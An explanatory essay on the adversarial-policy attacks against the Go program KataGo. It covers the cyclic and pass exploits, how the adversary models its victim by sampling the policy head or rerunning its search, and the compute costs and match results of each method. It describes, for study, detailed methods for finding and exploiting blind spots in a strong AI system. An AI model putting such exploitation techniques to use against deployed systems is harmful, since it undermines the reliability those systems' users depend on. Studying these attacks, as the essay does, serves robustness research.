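# Simulating KataGo's search or sampling its policy: two ways to model the victim in attacks on a Go AI

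## How the adversary predicts KataGo's moves, and what each method costs

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won most of their games against it, although human amateurs beat them easily.

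The attacking program, called the adversary, plans its moves by looking ahead, so it must predict how KataGo, the victim, will reply. Wang and colleagues built two ways to do this. The adversary can sample a likely reply from KataGo's neural network, which takes little computation, or it can rerun KataGo's own search at every reply it considers, which should be more accurate but takes far more computation.

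In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, which comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it (no "liberty"). A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround. The experiments used computer rules, which count the board largely as it stands, whereas human players first agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them.

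### KataGo and its strength

KataGo's network takes in a position and returns several outputs, two of which matter for play. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. A forward pass is one evaluation of one position, and the compute each method uses is counted below in forward passes.

KataGo can play directly from the policy head, but it plays much better when it searches. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each position added is called a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much a player searches.

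The policy head learns to predict which moves KataGo's search will favor. Its output is therefore a rough forecast of the move KataGo will play after searching, and an attacker might be able to rely on it alone. But the policy head learned from positions that KataGo reached in self-play, and an adversary steers the game towards unusual positions, where the forecast may be less accurate.

Wang and colleagues mostly attacked Latest, their name for the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They estimated its strength on the Elo scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professional players. Without search, Latest has a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move, it ranks within the world's top 500. Beyond about 128 visits it is superhuman, and at 512 its rating is near 4,500, more than 600 points above the top-ranked human.

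These figures are indirect estimates, made without matches between Latest and professionals. The estimate starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. It then uses games between programs and an extrapolation to higher visit counts to estimate Latest's strength. This assumes that strength is transitive, which is questionable because the paper's own adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. The 128-visit threshold is best treated as approximate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold for a newer KataGo network at 64 visits.

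### What the attacker may do, and the two adversaries

The adversary places stones or passes like any other player. The victim is a network with fixed weights, so it does not learn from its losses. The attacker may also feed any position to the victim's network and read the outputs, but may not look at the weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it.

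The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in Latest. It starts from random weights and trains by playing frozen versions of the victim, first weak ones and then stronger ones. It learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, since the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

The first result was the pass-adversary, which secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the areas that KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and KataGo scores nothing for areas that still contain the adversary's stones. KataGo had trained under these rules, so unfamiliar scoring does not explain the mistake. In 250 test games, Latest without search passed and lost 247 times, and its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game.

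Wang and colleagues responded with a hard-coded rule that lets the victim pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory the opponent cannot take. Latest with this rule is called Latest-def. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they added the rule so that later adversaries would not get stuck learning the pass trick.

The cyclic-adversary was trained against victims with that rule. It sets up a small group that looks dead and lures the victim into surrounding it with a large ring of stones. Then, over a hundred moves or more, it encircles the ring and captures it. A beginner with a few months of practice could often find the saving move. KataGo's value head typically shows a win probability above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network passes information around the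 ring without detecting when it returns to its starting point, and so counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

### One step of tree growth

In ordinary MCTS, each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree. From a position $x$ where the searching player is to move, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \hat\pi(x)[c] \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

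$S(c)$ is the number of positions in the tree at or below $c$, $\bar V(c)$ is their average value estimate, and $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to $c$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration; Wu used 1.1. The first part of the sum favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second part favors moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as $S(c)$ grows.

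When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages above it, which completes one visit. After the last visit, the program draws its move with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$. A low "temperature" $\tau$ makes the most-explored move nearly certain.

Ordinary MCTS uses the same network for both players. On the opponent's turns, it reverses the value term and looks for the reply that is worst for the searching player. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but would be a mistake for an adversary. The adversary's network has learned that the ring is in danger, so the simulated opponent would probably defend it, and the search would rate the trap as worthless.

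Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) keeps the selection formula for the adversary's turns but changes what happens at victim-nodes, the positions in the tree where it is the victim's turn.

### Sampling the policy head

The simplest version is A-MCTS-S, with S for "sample". At a victim-node $x$, the walk draws the next position at random from the victim's policy head:

$$c \sim \pi^{v}(x)$$

If the policy head gives a reply 30% probability, about 30% of the walks through that node follow it. The average value above the node then approaches the adversary's expected result against an opponent that samples its moves from the policy head, rather than one that plays the best move. This makes it worthwhile to set traps that best play would avoid.

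The method also changes the bookkeeping. Each position in the tree gets a weight:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it is the adversary's turn} \\ 1 & \text{if it is the victim's turn and the game is over} \\ 0 & \text{if it is the victim's turn and the game is not over} \end{cases}$$

In the selection formula, $S$ becomes the sum of these weights over the positions at or below a node, and $\bar V$ becomes the average weighted by them. The final choice of move also uses the weighted $S$. Unfinished victim-nodes probably get no weight because the adversary's value head has learned only from positions where the adversary was to move, so its estimates at those nodes would be unreliable. A finished game needs no estimate, so its result counts regardless of whose turn it is.

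A-MCTS-S is a perfect model of a victim that does not search. A variant, A-MCTS-S++, also assumes that the victim does not search, but it averages the policy head's predictions over rotations and reflections of the board because KataGo does so by default. The network's output can differ slightly between equivalent orientations of a position, and averaging corrects for this.

### Rerunning the search

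A-MCTS-R (R for "recursive") differs from A-MCTS-S only in how it predicts the victim's reply. At each victim-node, it runs a new tree search with the victim's network and uses the resulting move, instead of sampling one from the policy head. If this inner search uses the same number of visits and the same settings as the real victim, it models the victim perfectly. The attacker therefore needs to know those settings as well as be able to query the network.

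Even an exact simulation of the victim can predict the wrong move, because both the tree search and the final choice of move are partly random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim's search leads to one move 70% of the time and another 30%. The simulation has the same odds, but it will pick a different move from the victim 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

In a second invented example, the choice of victim model can decide the game. The adversary has surrounded a ring and can either capture it now, which wins 95% of the time, or play elsewhere first. Playing elsewhere wins 98% of the time if the victim leaves the ring alone, but only 5% if the victim defends it.

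Say the policy head gives the defensive moves a total probability of 2%. Under A-MCTS-S, delay is then worth

$$0.98 \times 98\% + 0.02 \times 5\% \approx 96\%$$

which beats capturing, so the adversary waits. Now say that the real victim searches, and that its search leads to a defensive move 90% of the time. Delay is really worth

$$0.10 \times 98\% + 0.90 \times 5\% \approx 14\%$$

and A-MCTS-R, which runs that search, would choose the capture. With these payoffs, delay is the better choice only if the victim defends less than about 3.2% of the time. The policy head does not have to be wildly wrong about most positions to cost the adversary the game. It has to underrate one defensive move at the moment when that move matters.

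The error also occurs in real games. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team studied ten games that the cyclic-adversary lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let the victim save it. The expert traced some of these mistakes to the assumption that the victim does not search. The adversary's weak general play, or misjudgments by its network, may explain others.

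### What the recursion costs

According to Wang and colleagues, recursion multiplies the adversary's computation by a factor equal to the victim's search budget. As an illustration, take an adversary with 200 visits per move, and suppose that half of the positions in its tree are victim-nodes. With a 64-visit victim, each of those 100 nodes needs a search of 64 forward passes, and the other 100 positions need one pass each:

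$$100 \times 64 + 100 = 6{,}500$$

In general, an adversary with $A$ visits that simulates a victim with $v$ visits needs $\frac{A}{2}(v+1)$ forward passes, assuming it runs one search per victim-node and reuses the result on later walks through that node. Plain sampling corresponds to $v=1$, so it takes 200 passes when $A=200$.

The 64-visit case takes 32.5 times as many forward passes as sampling, about half the factor that the paper states. The difference almost disappears if we count arithmetic operations instead. A forward pass through Latest takes about 33.4 billion operations, and one through the adversary's network takes 0.7 billion. The 100 passes through the victim's network therefore account for nearly all the computation in sampling, and recursion multiplies the number of those passes by $v$. The table gives both counts for other visit budgets.

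| Victim's visits | Forward passes per adversary move | Multiple of sampling, in passes | Multiple of sampling, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (A-MCTS-S) | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 900 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 64 | 6,500 | 32.5 | 63 |
| 128 | 12,900 | 64.5 | 125 |
| 4,096 | 409,700 | 2,048.5 | 4,012 |

A victim with 4,096 visits uses about 4,096 neural network passes to choose a move. An adversary that fully simulates this victim uses a hundred times as many for each reply. A-MCTS-S++ also takes more passes than plain sampling, because it averages the policy over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It uses 900 passes per reply, as many as simulating an 8-visit search.

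The figures are approximate. KataGo stores network outputs and reuses them when a position comes up again, which by Wu's estimate typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. An appendix to the final version of the paper counts one inner search for every adversary visit instead of every second visit, which would roughly double the recursive totals. With either correction, the growth is still proportional to $v$.

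Over a whole game the increase is smaller, because the real victim also has to search. If the adversary uses 600 visits, the usual setting in training, and the victim uses 4,096, one move by each side takes about 4,400 passes through the victim's network with sampling. With full recursion it takes about 1.23 million, roughly 280 times as many. Even with sampling, training the strongest cyclic-adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, most of which went into generating games. Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R only to test finished adversaries, mainly to find out how much a correct model of the victim could help.

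## Full games: when recursive simulation won more

To compare the two methods in full games, Wang and colleagues kept each trained adversary's network fixed and changed only how it predicted the victim's moves. In A-MCTS-R, the recursive method, the simulated victim searched with as many visits as the real one. The pass-adversary and an early version of the cyclic-adversary won many more games with recursion. For the final cyclic-adversary, recursion made no difference up to 128 victim visits, and larger simulations required too much compute to run.

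| Adversary | Adversary's visits | Victim's visits | Wins with sampling | Wins with recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, November 2022 | 200 | 32 | 80% | over 99% |
| Pass, November 2022 | 4,096 (sampling), 200 (recursion) | 64 | 54% | 49% |
| Pass, January 2023 | 200 | 8 | 15.3% | 87.8% |
| Pass, January 2023 | 200 | 16 | not stated | 8% |
| Cyclic, older version | 200 | up to 128 | lower than with recursion | 100% |
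| Cyclic, final version | 600 | up to 128 | nearly all | no improvement |

### The pass-adversary in November 2022

The pass-adversary trained only against victims that did not search. Its first victim was a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever its win rate passed 50%, it moved to a later network, ending with Latest. Sampling from the policy head was therefore an almost exact model of every opponent it trained against. When the victim searches, this model is wrong, and the adversary has also had no training against that kind of opponent. Recursive simulation corrects the model but does not make up for the lack of training.

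The first version of the paper tested this adversary with 200 visits per move. Against Latest with 32 visits, the adversary won 80% of its games with sampling and over 99% with recursion. When Latest had 64 visits, the adversary won 49% with recursion.

Recursion against 64 visits takes about 6,500 forward passes per move, so Wang and colleagues also tried a much larger sampling search that used a similar amount of computation. With 4,096 visits, or about 4,096 passes, sampling won 54%. The five-point lead means little by itself, since it would take roughly 770 games per method to distinguish a gap of that size from chance at the usual 95% level. But sampling got about the same result with fewer passes.

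The gap was wider when measured in arithmetic operations, with recursive simulation using about three times as many. Based on these figures, an attacker facing a 64-visit victim had no reason to simulate its search.

### The same adversary two months later

In January 2023, Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with settings closer to those people use for matches, and the same adversary did far worse. With sampling and 200 visits, it still won all 160 games against Latest without search, but only 15.3% when Latest used 8 visits. With recursion, it won 87.8% against 8 visits but only 8% against 16. From 32 visits upwards, the adversary could no longer exploit the victim.

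The appendix with these results does not give the number of games at 8 visits, but the gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance. Even if each method had played only 50 games, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 7% to 29% for sampling and about 76% to 95% for recursion.

The change of settings mattered more than the choice of victim model. At 32 victim visits, it turned a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. The paper's changelog does not list the individual settings, but one possible cause is the temperature, which controls how randomly the victim picks its final move. A small difference in randomness could have a large effect because the pass-adversary needs just one bad pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim spends 30 turns in positions where passing would lose the game. If it passes with a probability of 5% per turn, it will lose 79% of its games this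 way, compared with 14% if the probability is 0.5%.

Against the 8-visit victim, Wang and colleagues again gave sampling more visits, but this time it did not help. We would expect this if the main problem is the victim model, because more visits reduce the random error in the adversary's estimates but not the bias. In the earlier example of the surrounded ring, a larger sampling search would make the estimated value of delay more precise but still wrong.

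In the November evaluation, against a victim using 64 visits, a larger sampling search was at least as good a use of computation as recursion. In the January evaluation, against a victim using 8 visits, recursion took about 900 passes per move and reached a win rate that sampling did not approach even with extra visits. The victim's budgets differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but the January result deserves more weight because its settings are more realistic.

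It also shows how quickly the benefit can disappear. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the pass-adversary's limit at around 8 victim visits. In the games the adversary lost at that level, the victim kept playing until the board was very full. Once the victim's search reveals that passing loses, the victim does not pass, and predicting this accurately does not give the adversary another way to win.

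### The older cyclic-adversary

The cyclic-adversary's attack still works against victims that search much more. Wang and colleagues tested a version that had trained for 498 million steps against victims with up to 256 visits. With recursion and 200 visits per move, it won all 90 games against Latest-def at each setting tested up to 128 victim visits. A perfect score over 90 games is compatible with a true win rate as low as 96%, so the adversary could still lose a small share of games at each setting.

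The comparison used A-MCTS-S++, the version of sampling that averages the policy head's output over board orientations. It won less often than recursive simulation, and its win rate fell as the victim searched more. Each data point came from 60 games, so a measured win rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way, and the direction of the gap is more certain than its exact size.

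This is the clearest evidence that an adversary can lose games because it uses the wrong victim model. Both methods used the same network and the same number of adversary visits, so the network was already good enough to win nearly every game at these victim strengths. It won fewer games under sampling because sampling did not forecast the victim's replies well. The pass-adversary, by contrast, lost 92% of its games at 16 victim visits even though its forecast was accurate.

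Against a victim using 128 visits, recursion wins more but needs about 14 times as many forward passes as A-MCTS-S++. At 8 visits the two methods need about the same number, so any extra wins from recursion there take almost no extra compute.

### Why the final cyclic-adversary gained nothing

The final cyclic-adversary trained for 545 million steps and used 600 visits per move in its main evaluation. Wang and colleagues again compared sampling with recursion at up to 128 victim visits, with about 150 games for each data point. Recursion brought no improvement because sampling already won nearly every game. For example, sampling had won all 1,048 games against Latest-def without search.

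This is a ceiling effect. If sampling wins almost 100% of the time, an attack with a perfect model of the victim cannot win noticeably more often. The result is good evidence that recursion was unnecessary at these strengths, but not that sampling predicted the victim's moves well or that recursion would stay unnecessary against a stronger victim.

Seeing a difference between recursive simulation and sampling would have required a victim that sometimes beat the adversary, and simulating such a victim in full was impractical. Against a 4,096-visit victim, 150 games with recursive simulation would take as much computation as about 42,000 games with sampling.

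The researchers could still test improvements that needed less compute against a 4,096-visit victim. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More visits let it look further ahead, but this did not help and may have hurt. A-MCTS-S++, which takes a slightly more accurate reading of the policy head, did no better than plain sampling.

The most likely reason for the change between the two versions is the later stage of training, although the experiments do not test this directly. After the cyclic-adversary reached Latest-def without search, it played against Latest-def with 2 visits, then 4, and so on, doubling up to 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, it moved to the next level when its win rate reached 75%. It modeled the victim by sampling its policy throughout, but it played against the real victim, which did search, and the adversary's value head learned from the results.

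That could have taught the network part of what its victim model left out. If searching victims usually escape a certain kind of trap, the adversary loses those games, and its value head learns to give lower values to positions that lead to the trap. The adversary's search still samples the victim's next reply from the policy head, so this doesn't correct the prediction of that reply. But the lower values can steer the adversary, long before it reaches the trap, towards rings that a searching victim also fails to save. In those positions, the victim makes the same mistake with search as its policy head makes alone, so sampling the policy head predicts its replies adequately.

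The way the attack changed during training fits this explanation. An expert on the team studied a sample of games from each stage and found that after about 220 million steps, the adversary usually won with traps that the victim could still escape until just before the capture. These traps worked against a victim without search but almost never against one using 4,096 visits. The adversary struggled against searching victims until nearly 500 million steps. Its successful attacks on the 4,096-visit victim seemed to need at least three moves between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture. Towards the end of training, it set longer traps and began to win consistently. The 498-million-step version, which recursion helped so much, comes from around this transition.

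The older adversary also played with fewer visits than the final one (200 instead of 600), so some of the improvement may come from the larger search rather than from training. Playing the final network with 200 visits against the same victims would help separate the two causes.

Both adversaries were also trained with sampling, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. An adversary's policy head learns to imitate the moves its search selects, so a wrong victim model affects what it learns as well as how it plays. Recursion during training might have produced a stronger adversary, or the same one in fewer games, but tests with finished adversaries cannot show this. The choice of method matters little for the pass-adversary, because its training victims did not search. For the cyclic-adversary, recursion would have required far more computation. Against a 256-visit victim, one move by each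 side takes about 560 passes through the victim's network with sampling and about 77,000 with recursion.

### A second attack without simulated search

An attack on a different program gives some independent support to the idea that training can make up for a crude victim model. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how badly a game-playing program does against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. One target was a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. During its own search, the attacker sampled the opponent's replies from AlphaZero's policy head, much as A-MCTS-S does, but in the actual games it played against AlphaZero with search.

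In Go, the attacker found a highly effective exploit at every search budget tested, though it took much longer when AlphaZero searched more. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the work, in which the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit program's strength was between that of a top-300 player and slightly superhuman. The range is wide because nobody had tested the program against humans or KataGo.

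The exploit resembled the pass-adversary's. AlphaZero passed on a nearly full board and lost because the computer rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. Its search sometimes detected the problem, but too late to change the move. The policy head gave passing a low probability, so the search considered it only near the end of the game. The value head then rated the position after a pass as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but passing had already received so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

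Timbers and colleagues' attacker trained against a searching victim and could win most of its games at 800 visits. The pass-adversary trained only against victims without search, and in the January tests it failed at 16 visits even with an exact simulation. The victims and training runs differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training against search can matter more than simulating it during play.

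Such practice works only if the attacker wins some games. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit a version of AlphaZero from early in training, but not versions with at least twice as much training. They thought the attacker, which started from random weights, never found a win to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with weak victims and raising their strength in steps.

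### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues estimate training compute in GPU-days, or days of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Extrapolating from an earlier stage of the project, they estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days. Because this figure is a minimum, the percentages below are more likely to be too high than too low.

| Program | Training games | V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's compute |
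|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 92,000 | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Final cyclic-adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223.2 | 14.0% |
| KataGo (Latest) | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | 100% |

Training the cyclic-adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, mainly because the victim used tens of thousands of visits per move at the end of the adversary's training. Much of this late compute brought little improvement against victims using fewer visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, an earlier version already won 94% of its games against a victim using 4,096 visits, and the remaining thousand or so GPU-days added less than two percentage points.

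An accurate victim model may be possible with less compute. Wang and colleagues propose A-MCTS-VM (VM for "victim model"), in which the attacker copies the victim's network and trains the copy further to predict the moves that the searching victim plays against the adversary. The adversary then samples from this copy, which takes the same compute per move as A-MCTS-S. The copy would learn from the unusual positions that the adversary creates.

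To make the copy, the attacker would need the victim's weights, and the rules of the original attack do not allow access to them. A predictor could start from random weights instead, but training it would take a great many games. In simpler control tasks, other researchers needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate a victim, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to require more. Wang and colleagues leave the method for future work.

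## Single positions and partial simulation

The matches with full simulation stopped at 128 victim visits because stronger victims took too much computation to simulate. To find out whether recursion helps against stronger victims, Wang and colleagues looked for the losing moves in games the cyclic-adversary had lost. They also tried partial simulation, in which the simulated victim searches far less than the real one. Against a victim with a million visits, even a small amount of simulated search corrected some of the losing moves with little extra computation. The evidence consists of five positions and one small series of games.

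### How the adversary lost

The team's expert studied ten games that the adversary lost to a 1,600-visit victim. In all ten, the adversary had lured the victim into building a ring, or a ring with one stone missing.

In the four games where the adversary let a capturable ring escape, A-MCTS-R found the right move whenever the mistake came from assuming that the victim does not search. The paper does not report how many of the four mistakes A-MCTS-R corrected.

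In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. The victim broke out by taking some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. It may have recognized the danger, but these were also ordinary moves for a player finishing a game with a large lead. An early KataGo network seems to have survived some attacks by accident. When far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them saved the group under attack.

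Better prediction at the last moment could therefore have saved at most four of the ten games. It might also help earlier, for example by showing which surrounding stones the victim is likely to capture, but the expert did not test this.

### Replaying five lost positions

Against a victim with a million visits, the adversary won 41 of 50 games with sampling. The paper's main text calls the method A-MCTS-S and its appendix calls it A-MCTS-S++, but neither simulates the victim's search. The expert, Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, found that in five of the nine losses the adversary had trapped a ring and would have won with best play from both sides, but then made a mistake that let the victim escape.

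The researchers took the last winning position from each of these five games and ran the adversary's search again. The adversary always had 600 visits, while the simulated victim had between 1 and 100,000.

| Simulated visits | Correct moves in 5 positions | Wins in 50 games if each correction wins | Forward passes per adversary move | Computation per pair of moves, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
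| 1 (sampling) | 0 | 41 (82%) | 600 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 43 (86%) | 3,300 | 1.003 |
| 100 | 3 | 44 (88%) | 30,300 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 44 (88%) | 300,300 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 45 (90%) | 3 million | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 46 (92%) | 30 million | 31 |

The last two columns come from the earlier compute formula. The final column is the number of passes through the victim's network for one move by each side, including the real victim's million passes.

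The adversary used the same network and number of visits throughout, so the difference in these positions came from the victim model. Weak general play cannot fully explain the five mistakes, because the same network found the right moves once it had better predictions.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Sampling repeated its mistake in all five positions, and once recursion had found a correct move, it kept finding one at every higher setting. If each of the 25 recursive replays had been a coin toss, the probability of recursion being this consistent would have been about 1 in 4,300.

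The simulated victim only has to defend often enough to make the adversary capture now, so ten simulated visits can help predict a victim that uses a million. In the earlier capture-or-delay example, a 3.2% chance of defense was sufficient. If the threat to the ring is only a move or two away, a very short search may reveal it. The two positions that needed 10,000 and 100,000 simulated visits may have involved more distant threats, although the paper does not examine why they were harder.

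### How many more games this could win

If the adversary had won all five games after playing the correct move, its total would have risen from 41 wins to 46, or from 82% to 92%. This calculation makes three assumptions:

- The adversary plays well enough after the corrected move to convert its winning position.
- Recursion does not lose any of the 41 games that sampling won.
- The other four losses remain losses.

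In a real match, recursion would also change earlier moves, producing different games. Correcting these five mistakes could achieve at most 92%, but recursion as a whole could do better or worse.

Fifty games are also too few to measure the starting win rate precisely, since 41 wins are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 91%. It would take about 85 games with each method to distinguish an increase from 82% to 92% from chance at the usual 95% level, and about 270 for the smaller increase to 88% that 100 simulated visits might bring.

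A larger concern is that the researchers replayed only positions where sampling had failed, so the replays could show recursion correcting mistakes but not introducing new ones. For example, if the simulated victim defends a ring that the real victim would ignore, the adversary might abandon a trap that would have worked. Replaying decisive positions from the 41 wins would show how often this happens. The older cyclic adversary's perfect record with recursion is somewhat reassuring, but in that case the simulated victim searched as much as the real one.

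The selection also depends on the judgment of one player, a member of the research team, about which positions were winning. The paper prints all five positions, so other strong players can check that judgment.

### When partial simulation is cheap

Wang and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 victim visits adds about 600 × 100 = 60,000 visits per adversary move. The formula in the table counts half as many inner searches, or about 30,000 visits. Tseng and colleagues also estimate that about 300 of an adversary's 600 visits call the victim's network. The simulation therefore adds only about 3% to 6% to the million visits that the real victim uses.

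Three of the five corrections need only 100 simulated visits, and the benefit per unit of computation falls quickly after that. The other two need 100,000 visits, which raises the total computation per pair of moves about thirtyfold. Fully simulating the million-visit victim would raise it about three hundredfold and could not have improved on the result at 100,000 in these five positions.

Partial simulation adds relatively little computation only when the real victim searches a great deal. Even against a 4,096-visit victim, simulating 100 visits would multiply the computation for a pair of moves by almost eight, because the adversary would use far more passes than the victim.

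Wang and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might also help during training, where the same arithmetic applies. At the end of the cyclic-adversary's training, the victim used 131,072 visits per move, and 100 simulated visits would have added about 23% to the computation needed to generate games. Earlier in training, when the victim searched less, the percentage increase would have been much larger. An attacker could therefore sample at first and add simulation later, although an adversary that had adapted to sampling might need time to adjust.

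### Partial simulation in full games

Full games can show which moves recursion makes worse as well as which it corrects. Wang and colleagues played one series of games with partial simulation, against a victim with 8,192 visits. They chose a weaker cyclic-adversary, trained for 503 million steps instead of 545 million and using 128 visits instead of 600. Its win rate with sampling was well below 100%, which left room for improvement.

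The researchers varied the number of simulated visits and played 48 games at each setting. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with more simulation, including at settings far below the victim's real 8,192 visits, though not at every step. The researchers attribute the unevenness to the small number of games, which is plausible. With 48 games, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Two settings would have to differ by about 20 points to be clearly distinguishable, so the upward trend is better evidence than a comparison of any two settings.

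In this match, 100 simulated visits would take about 6,500 forward passes per adversary move, fewer than the victim uses for its own move. The result therefore supports partial simulation as a way to improve the adversary with a practical amount of compute, at least at this stage of training. The version that gained from full simulation had trained for only 5 million fewer steps, so the two positive results for cyclic-adversaries in full games come from almost the same point in training and do not show how much a fully trained adversary would gain. Wang and colleagues planned a larger series against a million-visit victim.

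### Cheaper models and later work

A-MCTS-VM is a proposal to train a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. It would need only about a fiftieth of the forward passes that simulating 100 visits takes. Training examples would also be easy to get, since every game against the victim records the moves it chose after searching.

The copy would have to predict the result of a long search in one forward pass, which is difficult. It would also need regular updates, because the adversary keeps changing the positions it creates. Partial simulation has neither problem and does not require the victim's weights. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so a real attacker could use either method.

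The follow-up by Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against defended versions of KataGo and other networks, but still queried the victim's network directly at victim-nodes, which takes less compute than simulating its search. It reports no comparison with partial recursion or A-MCTS-VM. Its tests against victims that search heavily used up to 65,536 visits, so they do not replace the planned million-visit match.

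The follow-up by Tseng and colleagues tested how much three adversaries depended on search. With 600 visits, the adversaries won 81% to 91% of their games against victims using 512 visits. With 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%. Without search, and therefore without a victim model during play, they won 13% to 29%. The trained networks alone accounted for some of the wins, and search with a simple victim model accounted for most of the rest.

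An adversary can win some games while modeling a different program from the one it is playing. Wang and colleagues played the cyclic-adversary against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, while it still sampled its predictions from KataGo's network. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The low win rates cannot be attributed to the wrong victim model alone, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

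Accurate simulation may matter more for some attacks than for others. The gift-adversary, one of three adversaries in the follow-up, induces the victim to give away two stones in a way that brings a dead group back to life. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the victim must search the gift enough to find it attractive, but not enough to discover the consequences. Pelrine could reproduce the attack against a victim with one visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. A recursive model could represent this balance directly, but sampling the victim's policy does not, so the adversary presumably learned it from the results of its training games.

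The newer adversaries would also make a good test of partial simulation. One of them, the continuous-adversary, won only 27% of its games against a KataGo network with 65,536 visits, so it has plenty of room to improve. Simulating 100 visits would add less than half the computation the victim uses for each move.

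## Does more search protect the victim?

KataGo loses less often to the cyclic-adversary when it searches more, but changing the result of many games takes an enormous amount of search. Part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack, because sampling KataGo's policy predicts its replies less accurately as it searches more.

### Match results at up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues tested the final cyclic-adversary with sampling and 600 visits per move.

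| Victim | Victim's visits | Search threads | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-def | 4,096 | 1 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1 million | 10 | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10 million | 1,024 | 50 | 72% |

The two largest searches are far beyond normal use. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used only 80,000 visits when it beat professionals. With only 50 games, the attack's true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% may be due to chance. The drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be due to chance.

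To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers split the victim's search across 10 or 1,024 threads that search the tree in parallel. Each thread chooses its path before the others' results are in, so a player with more threads is weaker at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues cite a KataGo benchmark in which the loss was about 2 Elo points per thread. At that rate, 10 threads would lower the victim's rating by about 18 points, which hardly matters, and 1,024 threads would lower it by more than 2,000. The second figure is surely too high, but even a quarter of it would cancel the roughly 490 points that KataGo normally gains from ten times as many visits. The result at one million visits is therefore the better guide to what search can do.

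The Elo scale also makes it possible to compare the benefit of search here with its benefit in ordinary games. If the adversary wins a share $w$ of its games, its lead over the victim is

$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{w}{1-w}$$

This gives the adversary a lead of 623 points at 4,096 visits (97.3%) and 263 points at one million (82%). The victim's visits doubled almost eight times between these settings, so it gained about 45 points per doubling. Because few games were played at one million visits, the gain could be anywhere from about 28 to 61 points. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that an earlier KataGo network gains about 148 points per doubling in ordinary play between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. Search therefore helps against the cyclic-adversary, but only about a third as much as against a normal opponent.

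### Why a falling win rate is ambiguous

A searching victim sometimes finds a defensive move that a sampling adversary did not predict. The victim has played better in that game, but it is more robust only if it would also survive an attacker that predicted the defense, which a match against a sampling adversary cannot test.

If recursive simulation had turned the adversary's five correctable losses at one million visits into wins, the victim's gain per doubling of visits would have fallen from 45 Elo points to about 25. Five of the victim's nine wins at that setting may therefore depend on the adversary's poor forecasts.

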